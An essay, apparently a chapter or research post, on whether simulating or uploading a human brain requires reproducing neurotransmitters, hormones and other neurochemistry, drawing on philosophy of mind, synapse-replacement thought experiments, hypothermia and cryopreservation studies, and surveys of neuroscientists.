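A simulated accountant who learns from mistakes needs a number that plays dopamine's role in learning. Some philosophers doubt that numbers could play the role of the brain's chemicals, even in a model that included every chemical.

### Adding, uncorking and digesting

Functionalism is the view that something is a mind, a belief or a pain because of what it does, not what it is made of. Daniel Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), compares minds with spark plugs, which can be any colour or material as long as they fit the engine and deliver a spark. Functionalists usually add that mental states are multiply realizable, which means that a single kind of mental state, such as pain, can occur in physically very different systems (*Multiple Realizability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

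Medium independence is a stronger property than multiple realizability. A process is medium-independent if different materials can carry it out because only its formal structure matters. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, traces the term to the philosopher John Haugeland and contrasts the two properties. Removing a cork is multiply realizable, since corkscrews can be steel or plastic, but it isn't medium-independent, because every corkscrew has to be rigid enough to move a real cork. Addition is medium-independent, because beads, gears and transistors can all do it if they have enough distinguishable states.

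Digestion is the standard example of a process that depends on its medium. The conference abstract *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) follows the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini in defining digestion by particular chemical changes to particular substances. A program can calculate how enzymes break down a sandwich, but it doesn't digest the sandwich. A program that simulates a pocket calculator does add, because addition doesn't depend on a particular medium.

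If a model is judged by its behaviour, thinking resembles adding in at least one way, because a computer can pass on the results, which are words, choices and commands to muscles. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, notes that a chess move can appear on a screen, in speech or on a board because people easily translate between them. She warns that this doesn't show which materials could carry out the process that produces the move. But if a number representing dopamine leads a simulated person to choose the rewarded button, that choice is as usable as a living person's.

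The 2026 abstract argues that some neurotransmitters are vehicles of computation, meaning the physical states that a computation operates on. Philosophers who think the brain computes have usually given this role to the rate and timing of spikes, which silicon can reproduce. The abstract lists three possibilities if neurotransmitters also have this role: some of the brain's cognitive operations may not be computations, the brain may not perform the kind of computation that existing theories describe, or some computations may depend on their physical medium.

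Any of these would be a problem for the theory that the brain is a medium-independent computer, but none would prevent a simulation. The atmosphere is not a computer, yet weather models work because their equations predict its behaviour well enough. A program can likewise calculate what dopamine does to a synapse whether or not dopamine is a vehicle of computation.

### Dennett on brains and the bodies they control

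Dennett was a functionalist, but he thought that a mind's materials matter. He starts with a ship whose wheel is far from its rudder. If a motor moves the rudder, the wheel only has to send information, and it makes no difference whether the signal travels as electricity, light or radio waves. Some parts of the nervous system are similar, such as the auditory nerve, which a wire can replace if it is damaged, as long as both ends connect properly.

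Most of the nervous system is less well insulated. Animals controlled their bodies with slow chemical signals long before they had nerves, and nervous systems evolved on top of this older chemistry and had to work with it. As a result, signals change between electrical and chemical form at almost every junction between neurons. Dennett compares receptors to locks that only certain molecules can open. Someone could in principle change all the locks and use different molecules as keys, but he thinks this is impossible in practice because too much of the body's information processing already depends on the existing ones.

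His other reason is speed, because a brain made of slow media could not react before a thrown stone arrives. Dennett sees no other good reason why materials should matter. He says adrenaline contains no more anger than a bottle of whiskey contains silliness. In a later paper, *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?* (2015), he calls the interplay of neurons, neuromodulators and hormones a central feature of cognition, but denies that any of them is a special medium of experience.

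### When the body is simulated too

Neither of Dennett's reasons is a strong objection to a simulation that includes the body. When a simulated adrenal gland releases cortisol, the program raises a number, and the simulated receptors respond to that number. A programmer could change the units for cortisol throughout the program without changing how the simulated person behaves. This would be like changing all the receptors in a living body at once to fit a different chemical, which nobody could do.

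Speed matters only relative to the surroundings, as Dennett himself argues. If the stone is simulated too, the simulated person can still dodge it in time, even if the program runs at a hundredth of normal speed. Talking to people outside the simulation would be harder, because an answer that normally takes two seconds would take more than three minutes.

*questioning computationalism*, a discussion on LessWrong, makes a similar point about body temperature. Whether a simulated person reaches for a blanket depends on the simulated temperature, not the temperature of the computer chip, provided that the model represents the effects of temperature on the body in enough detail.

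Dennett accepts that a person could in principle survive being moved to a completely different medium, but only if the information transferred covered the whole body, not just the nervous system. This requirement may be too strict, since people with spinal injuries can still have strong emotions.

A simulated brain connected to a living body, however, would need sensors for real cortisol and a supply of real hormones, so Dennett's point about locks would apply again wherever the two connect.

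### Cao's argument

Cao makes a case that applies inside the brain as well as at its border with the body. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Whether another material could do the brain's work depends on the laws of nature, not on what people can imagine. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some mental states have different physical bases in different creatures. Cao treats this as a bet that evidence can make better or worse.
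2. What a part has to do limits what it can be made of. The brain's colour does no work, yet a green brain that functioned identically is probably impossible, because no collection of green materials would have all the other properties it needs.
3. Neurons do much more than pass on all-or-nothing spikes. They respond to diffusing gases and to glial cells, and their own activity changes how they will respond later. Cao counts these internal changes as part of a neuron's output.
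4. The brain's signalling is bound up with keeping its cells alive, because evolution reused substances that cells already contained. Dopamine, for example, affects blood flow as well as neurons.
5. A replacement would therefore have to do so many connected jobs that very few materials could manage them all.

The biology in this argument is sound, and much of it also appears in Thagard's 2002 paper. The weak point is the assumption that a replacement must do every job the way the original does. Cao cites two philosophers, Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett, who argue that one part can differ if others compensate. Lobster circuits compensate in this way and can produce the same rhythm with very different settings. But they all use the same kinds of ion channel and transmitter, so they show only that the amounts can vary, not the materials.

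Cao also limits her conclusion to the organisation of a whole brain in ordinary life, and says she is not arguing about conscious experience. She is agnostic or even optimistic about other materials producing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because artificial networks have already had striking successes there.

### Replacing one synapse

Suppose a surgeon replaces one excitatory synapse in a living brain with an electronic device. If the device only has to pass on spikes, it can detect each one and inject a current into the receiving neuron. The computer that linked pairs of crab neurons in Morozova and colleagues' experiments did much the same.

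To respond to dopamine as well, the device needs a sensor that can distinguish dopamine from noradrenaline, a very similar molecule. It also has to store a record of the last two seconds or so of activity, because dopamine strengthens only synapses that were recently active.

Engineers have begun to make such parts. NTU's *Nature Electronics Paper* (2022) reports an artificial neuron that detects and releases dopamine. Its sensor needs a concentration of at least about one micromole per litre. That is sensitive enough to detect the burst of dopamine at a release site, but not the background level in the brain, which is usually less than a tenth of that. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a 2020 device that Keene and colleagues connected directly to living dopamine cells. The dopamine changed the strength of the connection, as it can in a real synapse.

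The device has to produce nitric oxide as well as detect it, because neighbouring synapses and blood vessels respond to the gas. At the brain's average density, about 300,000 synapses lie within a tenth of a millimetre of any point. Losing one source of the gas would hardly affect them, but if surgeons replaced most of the synapses in the area with devices that didn't produce it, the signal would disappear.

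For cortisol, the device needs another sensor and rules that imitate both the fast and the slow effects. It can't rely on the neuron for the slow effects, because the neuron responds by making proteins that an electronic device can't use.

| Requirement | Device in a living brain | Simulation of the whole brain and body |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on spikes | Detect each spike and inject a current | Add a number to the receiving neuron's input |
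| Respond to dopamine | A selective sensor and a record of recent activity | Read the local dopamine level and a stored trace of recent activity |
| Respond to and release nitric oxide | A sensor and a supply of the gas | Read and update a level for the surrounding tissue |
| Respond to cortisol | A sensor and adjustments over minutes and days | Read the level in the blood and update slow variables |
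| Survive in the tissue | Power, cooling and materials that don't harm cells | Nothing |

The list would grow with every other substance that affects the synapse. The substances may also alter one another's effects, so testing each alone might not be enough. If engineers tried each at a low and a high level, there would be 8 combinations for three substances, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty.

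Modellers have to discover these responses too, and a program that leaves out cortisol is as wrong as a device that does. But a program never has to convert between molecules and numbers, since every part of the simulated tissue is already numerical. If modellers discover another response, they can add it to all the synapses by changing the code.

Replacing a brain gradually creates far more of these conversions. Suppose that engineers replace a fraction *p* of the neurons, chosen at random. The fraction of synapses that join a living neuron to an artificial one is then

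2*p*(1 − *p*)

The share of synapses that connect an artificial neuron to a living one is 18% when a tenth of the neurons are artificial and 50% when half are. In a brain with 100 trillion synapses, 50 trillion would then have to work with living chemistry on one side and electronics on the other. When every neuron is artificial, the share falls to zero, but the neurons still have to interact with real glial cells, blood and the rest of the body. A simulation that also includes these has no such boundaries inside it.

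### How exact a copy has to be

The idea of replacing neurons one by one comes from arguments about consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines swapping each neuron for a chip that does the same thing, so that the person's behaviour never changes. He argues that it would be strange if the person's experience faded while they went on talking normally.

In the talk *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) credits Cao's influence and questions the starting point, the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in different hardware. He doubts that this idea makes sense, because functional similarity is a matter of degree. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or a person might lift an arm a millimetre higher than before. Such differences may not matter much, but he expects them to accumulate as the replacement goes on.

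Chalmers replies that the brain is noisy, so a copy only has to stay within the range of what the original might have done. This resembles Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulation. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change through use and never respond to the same stimulus in quite the same way twice, so comparing single responses misses how differences build up.

Both could be right, but about different kinds of error. Suppose the timing of a neuron's spikes varies with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, and a chip adds an independent random error of 0.2 milliseconds. The total variation is √(1² + 0.2²), or 1.02 milliseconds, which would be very hard to tell from the original. But if the chip makes a synapse 1% too strong each time it learns, then after 100 such errors the synapse is 2.7 times as strong as it should be, unless something corrects it. Modellers should therefore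 worry more about small consistent errors in learning than about random errors in single spikes.

Godfrey-Smith concedes that a present-day computer might still reproduce everything that matters much. In an earlier paper, *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), he also accepts that a robot can genuinely perceive and learn, even if the details differ from an animal's. If a model is judged by its behaviour, these concessions cover most of what its makers need.

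His main doubt is about experience, which he suspects depends partly on large-scale electrical rhythms in the brain. He thinks an artificial system would need something physically like those rhythms, not just a model of them. A computer simulating a brain would represent the rhythms as numbers, while the currents in its chips would follow a quite different pattern. Another philosopher, Ned Block, objects that even if replacing the hardware left behaviour unchanged, assuming that experience was also unchanged would beg the question.

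### Whether anyone could afford the simulation

Chirimuuta shifts the argument from what is possible in principle to what is feasible. She calls a system's functions "practically medium independent" if a formal description of the system accounts for all its known abilities and engineers can implement that description in a fundamentally different material with the resources people could reasonably have. An ordinary computer meets this standard, but she thinks the brain does not, because present neural networks leave out too much to reproduce all the brain's abilities, and a description that included its molecular signals would take too much computing to run.

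She expects no workable description in between because brains evolved under pressure to save energy. She illustrates this with an arm used for signalling. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm carries one bit of information. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, it carries four bits, but the code relies on how arms move and is harder to transfer to, say, a candle. To signal with little energy, brains probably exploit many physical properties of living cells. Digital computers leave most of their material's properties unused and need extra energy to keep those properties from disturbing the signal.

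The argument explains well why a brain can run on about 17 watts, but it doesn't show that a simulation is infeasible. A code that is hard to transfer to a candle can still be easy to describe, since a computer needs only four bits to record which of the 16 angles the arm is at. Chirimuuta quotes a figure of about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster. That is nearly 120,000 times as much as the brain uses, yet people build and run such clusters.

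Whether simulating the brain's chemistry is feasible depends on how detailed the description has to be. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computation, so simulating every molecule in the brain is hopeless. Tracking concentrations takes far less, and by the earlier rough estimate the largest supercomputers are already fast enough for it. Chirimuuta's conclusion therefore holds only if, in most of the brain, behaviour depends on much finer detail than concentrations. She calls for estimates of how much computation chemical simulation would take, and acknowledges that one extremely simplified model of the cortex did surprisingly well against a more detailed one.

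Another philosopher, Zoe Drayson, objects to this argument on different grounds. She says that computation is medium independent by definition, and that the physical properties of neurons affect only how the brain carries it out. Chirimuuta replies that we can't learn from the definition whether anyone could run the brain's computations in another material. She is right that feasibility needs separate evidence, but claims that a simulation is infeasible need it too. Her own claim also covers more than behaviour, since the human-like AI she considers infeasible on digital hardware would have consciousness and understanding.

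### Minds with other chemistries

In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with Cao, Godfrey-Smith and Block that probably only another biological neuron could match everything a real one does. They also grant that humanlike consciousness may need something close to human biology. But they deny that this settles whether other kinds of consciousness could exist in other materials.

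In their own argument, Pober and Schwitzgebel assume that at least a thousand species capable of complex communication and cooperation have evolved or will evolve in the observable universe, which has a trillion or so galaxies. These species probably don't all share our chemistry. For example, life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of 20 amino acids, but chemists have found thousands of other sets that could work about as well. If only species with our chemistry were conscious, humans would be suspiciously lucky. However, only conscious beings can wonder about their luck, so the coincidence may be less surprising than Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest.

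The argument is about consciousness, but its assumptions also bear on behaviour. If sophisticated behaviour can evolve with other chemistries, it does not in general require dopamine or cortisol. A model of a human brain would still have to reproduce the effects of those substances, because the rest of the brain evolved to work with them.

Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computers. Pober would assume that current chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel is open to the possibility. Once we grant that other chemistries can support consciousness, he sees no good reason to rule out silicon in particular if it can produce sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

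## Reproducing a particular person

A model could reproduce the effects of dopamine and cortisol in people generally without behaving like any particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom's "individual" standard also requires most of one person's memories and skills. How much of that person's own chemistry the model needs to meet this standard depends partly on how long each of their chemical differences from other people lasts.

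### Chemical traits and passing states

Chemical traits last for years. They include the density of a receptor in one brain region, a person's usual level of a hormone, and the version of an enzyme that their genes encode. A passing state is whatever the levels are at the moment of the scan, such as high cortisol after a bad night.

Some inherited traits affect behaviour. Many people of East Asian descent inherit a barely working version of a liver enzyme that breaks down acetaldehyde, a toxic product of alcohol. Drinking makes them flush and feel ill, and people with two copies of this version hardly drink. If a modeller simulated one of these people with the common version of the enzyme, the simulated person would lose a good reason to avoid alcohol.

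The earlier one-neuron model, with a gain of 1 + *m* and a time constant of one hour, shows why traits matter more in the long run. The modulator's resting level is the trait, and its level at the time of the scan is the state. Suppose a person's resting level is 0.8, the population average is 0.5, and the input is 10 above threshold.

| Version | Firing rate at the start | After 3 hours | After a week |
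|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Right resting level, wrong starting level | 15 | 17.9 | 18 |
| Wrong resting level, right starting level | 18 | 15.1 | 15 |

Errors in a copy's traits are permanent, while errors in its initial state usually fade. In a system with two stable states, however, a wrong starting level can leave the copy permanently in the wrong stable state.

### Restarting a silent brain

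Besides the most recent memories, a scan would probably lose the contents of working memory, which may exist only as ongoing activity. Sandberg and Bostrom think it "very unlikely" that an emulation needs this activity. If it did, most scanning methods they consider would be useless. As evidence that people can do without it, they cite people who recover from comas or from nearly drowning in cold water after their brain activity has stopped for a time.

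Surgeons sometimes stop the brain's electrical activity on purpose. To repair the large artery above the heart, they cool the patient and then stop the circulation. Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, monitored 109 such patients during cooling. Electrical activity on the scalp disappeared at 17.8 °C on average, but only 60% of patients had lost it by the time they reached 18 °C or had been cooled for 30 minutes. In the other patients, stopping the blood supply would normally end the activity soon afterwards.

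*Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs* (Percy, Widman and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of 29 patients with mentally demanding jobs whose circulation had been stopped for an average of 27 minutes, with cold as the brain's only protection. Each patient and someone close to them, usually a spouse, rated how much the patient had changed. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change", patients averaged 3.01 and their relatives 3.00, and the memory scores were also close to 3. A spouse may well notice changes in character that a memory test would miss. But 16 of the 45 patients contacted did not reply, and they may have fared worse.

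CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function* compares patients' test results before and after surgery. It reports new deficits in 11 of 29 patients whose circulation had stopped and in 13 of 33 who had similar surgery without this. The surgery itself therefore seems to cause some memory problems. A larger trial, which the American College of Cardiology's *Cognitive Effects During Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (2023) summarises, followed 251 patients for four weeks. Their average cognitive scores hardly changed, although they lost some grey matter. The surgeons in that trial kept blood flowing to the brain, so it is weaker evidence about restarting a brain whose activity has stopped.

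Outcomes are worse after accidental cooling. *Outcome of accidental hypothermia with or without circulatory arrest* (Ravn, Agersnap and colleagues, 2012) describes seven people whose circulation stopped after a boat accident in 2 °C water. Their median body temperature was 18.4 °C. Doctors revived all seven by warming and oxygenating their blood outside the body, but afterwards six had mild to moderate cognitive problems and one had severe ones. Lack of oxygen can damage neurons, so the loss of brain activity may not have caused these problems.

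In 2002, a 56-year-old fireman fell through the ice while skating, and rescuers found him under water without a pulse. When he regained consciousness, he recognised his wife immediately. His last memory was of falling in and trying to climb back onto the ice, so he had lost very little from before the shutdown. He had more trouble forming new memories, with amnesia for about the first 24 hours after his rescue and scores still well below average on memory tests a year later.

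Such recoveries are better evidence about electrical activity than about slow chemistry, because cold slows chemical reactions without stopping them. If reactions slow two- to threefold for every 10 degrees of cooling, those in a brain at 18 °C run at 12 to 27% of their normal speed. A 27-minute arrest is then equivalent to only three to seven minutes of normal chemistry. A hormonal effect with a time constant of several hours would barely change in that time.

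Vitrification, which uses antifreeze chemicals to cool tissue into a glass without forming ice, stops the chemistry almost completely. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdas and colleagues (2026) vitrified slices of mouse brain and whole mouse brains. Electrical signals returned spontaneously in the thawed hippocampus, according to a statement from the researchers' university, FAU, *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (2026). The researchers could also trigger long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that probably underlies much learning. Physiologists keep brain slices alive in artificial fluid with standard salt levels, so the tissue evidently did not need its original ions.

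No mouse woke up, so the experiment can't show whether memories survived. German calls it a proof of principle in BBC Science Focus' *We’re closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*. In all these cases, living cells also rebuilt their own ion gradients and transmitter supplies. A simulation can start from typical values instead, but its levels will settle at the right values only if it has the right traits.

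### What a scan can recover

Electron microscopy captures few of the molecules that determine how neurons work, but Sandberg and Bostrom think a neuron's shape may reveal whether it excites or inhibits others. They are less sure how much shape can reveal about the strength of a synapse or the modulator it releases. One remedy they describe is to image the tissue first, then cut out selected pieces with a laser and analyse their chemistry.

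Another option is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can distinguish single synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that molecular labels survive the process. But each label marks only the molecule it binds to, so researchers have to decide in advance which receptors and channels to look for.

A scan can recover only what the preservation method keeps. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to lock proteins in place, then add antifreeze and store the brain in deep cold. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) expect this method to keep proteins, fats, carbohydrates, DNA and RNA where they were. The method stops all activity and lets the electrical and chemical gradients run down.

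| Property | In preserved tissue | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme variants | Readable from the DNA in a small sample | A blood or saliva sample |
| Receptor densities | The proteins remain, but each type needs a label | Scans of the living person, for some receptors |
| Usual hormone levels | Indirect clues from gene activity | Repeated blood tests; hair, for average cortisol over months |
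| Ion concentrations | Lost | Typical values for healthy people |
| Momentary modulator levels | Unlikely to survive accurately | The model's own activity, once it is running |

In *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), a biologist objects that a scan would also have to measure the chemical marks that control genes in every nucleus, rare molecules in every synaptic spine and the exact concentration of every ion in every compartment. Fixatives also alter the tissue's chemistry. The ions are probably the smallest of these problems, since healthy people differ little in potassium, for example, and a model can recalculate its gradients. The rare molecules are more worrying because some may help set the strength of a synapse, and nobody can yet read all of them across a whole brain. The biologist also warns that a scan would record a dying brain, which is a real danger if preservation starts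 late.

An image of a chilled brain might also lack connections that the living brain would have restored when warmed. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite an experiment in which spines on hippocampal neurons disappeared in the cold and reappeared in the same places on warming.

In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng argues that a wiring diagram is not enough even for a worm. Deng also wants the chemical signature of each connection and images of activity throughout the animal as it behaves. Jeffrey Brown, who works in the same laboratory, says scientists have not agreed on what would be "good enough".

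### What neuroscientists expect

In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists what stores long-term memories and whether a preserved brain would keep them. They received 312 responses, 33 from specialists in memory traces and 279 from people listed in the programme of a computational neuroscience conference. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group they reached responded, so the answers may not represent the field.

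About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. But most also thought that extracting a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Fewer than half (45.6%) agreed that a static snapshot of the whole brain, including its biomolecules, would be enough to read out a specific memory, and 32.1% disagreed.

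When the researchers asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% of respondents chose recordings of changing neural activity and only 15.2% chose chemical and electrical gradients. *how likely is brain preservation to work* concludes from the data that the main objection to preservation was the lack of recordings from the individual brain.

The median estimate was a 41% chance that a brain preserved under ideal conditions would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, with few near the median. Specialists gave a median of 30% and the others 50%, a difference that could be due to chance.

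Respondents also estimated the probability that an emulation could reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median was 40% if the emulation used a map of the animal's preserved brain and recordings only from other members of its species, and 62% if the recordings came from the same animal. Many respondents evidently expect individuals to differ in ways that a structural map and typical cell properties would miss. These estimates are opinions about an untried technique, and they concern memory, not temperament. In *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, Middlebrooks (2025) and five experts discussed the still unsolved problem of reading even one "nontrivial" memory from wiring alone.

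### The argument from personality

One writer on the forum LessWrong argues that people want to upload their personalities, not just their brains, and that a personality includes its chemistry. Alcohol changes how people behave, and the writer reports becoming more nervous on supposed cognitive enhancers and less nervous on blood-pressure drugs. Hormones can have similar effects that last for years. The writer would also upload the nerves outside the brain, partly because the gut contains most of the body's serotonin. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly any serotonin passes from the blood into the brain.

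The writer also sees uploading as a chance to carefully improve a person's chemistry. People don't choose their chemistry, and it may have little to do with who they would like to be.

A commenter replied that we regard people as the same when they are on drugs, hormonal or very angry, so brain chemistry shouldn't worry us much. Others answered that those changes are usually limited, and that replacing all of a brain's biochemistry would be a far larger change. People also worry about permanent changes, especially in others. Some couples divorce because one partner no longer sees the other as the person they fell in love with.

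The replies are right about permanence. A drunk person sobers up because the body clears the alcohol and the brain returns to its usual state. A copy with somebody else's chemical traits would settle into a different usual state and stay there. But a copy needs to match only those of the original's chemical levels that differ enough between people to affect behaviour. The writer's examples don't show that it needs to match them all.

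Improving the chemistry is a different project from reproducing the person. A calmer copy might be glad of the change, but it would behave less like the original. Modellers would also need a faithful copy for comparison, or they couldn't tell an improvement from a mistake in the scan.

### A copy with average chemistry

If modellers capture a person's wiring and synaptic strengths correctly but use population averages for modulator receptors, ion channels, hormone levels and enzymes, the averaging itself might cause some of the copy's problems. In 2002, Jorge Golowasch and colleagues averaged the ion channel settings of many model neurons that all fired one spike per burst. The resulting model neuron fired three spikes per burst.

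Averaging values across people can fail when quantities compensate for each other. Suppose a circuit works only when two quantities multiply to 1. One person might have 2 and 0.5, and another 0.5 and 2. Both quantities average 1.25, which gives a product of about 1.56, so a circuit with average values would fail. Using a complete set of values from one healthy donor would avoid this error, but the donor's chemistry might not suit the wiring of the person being reproduced.

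Old memories would probably survive best. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, report that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, though conclusive proof is missing. In animals, blocking protein production around the time of training disrupts a new memory, but blocking it six or more days later does not affect recall, so old memories don't seem to depend on uninterrupted protein production. They would be at risk if the brain stores part of them in each neuron's own ion channels, which this copy would lack. The modellers also couldn't use one average number of glutamate receptors for every synapse, because the number at each synapse helps set its strength.

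If a copy's usual chemistry differed from the original's, some memories might be slightly harder to recall, even if they were intact. In 1969, Donald Goodwin and colleagues found that people who had learned material while drunk did better on some memory tests if they were drunk again than if they were sober.

Skills would probably survive too, but the copy might not perform them as well. People with Parkinson's disease can lose fluent movement when their medication wears off and regain it soon after the next dose, so the skill outlasts the shortage of dopamine. Ordinary differences in dopamine between people have much smaller effects. A common gene variant changes how fast an enzyme breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, but a 2008 meta-analysis by Jennifer Barnett and colleagues found that it had little effect on most cognitive tests.

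If a copy had average dopamine traits instead of the person's own, its habits would start out much the same but might then drift, because dopamine affects learning. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported that, among more than 3,000 people with Parkinson's disease, 17% of those taking drugs that imitate dopamine had problems with gambling, shopping, sex or eating, compared with 7% of the others. The patients were not assigned the drugs at random, but such problems often fade when doctors reduce the dose, which suggests that the drugs contribute to them. Giving the copy average dopamine traits would usually be a milder change than taking these drugs.

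Mood is the most likely to change. In 2009, Tony Tang and colleagues compared depressed patients taking the antidepressant paroxetine with patients taking a placebo. Neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards worry and low mood, fell much more on the drug, even among patients whose depression had improved equally. A copy of an unusually anxious person might therefore be calmer if it were given average serotonin traits, but it would probably still be more anxious than most people, because its wiring would still hold learned fears and ways of thinking.

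This copy could well meet Sandberg and Bostrom's "individual" standard, which stresses memories and skills. They also describe a stricter test, in which people who know the original can't tell the copy's responses from the original's. The copy might pass this test in a short conversation about the past but fail it after living with the original's family for a month.
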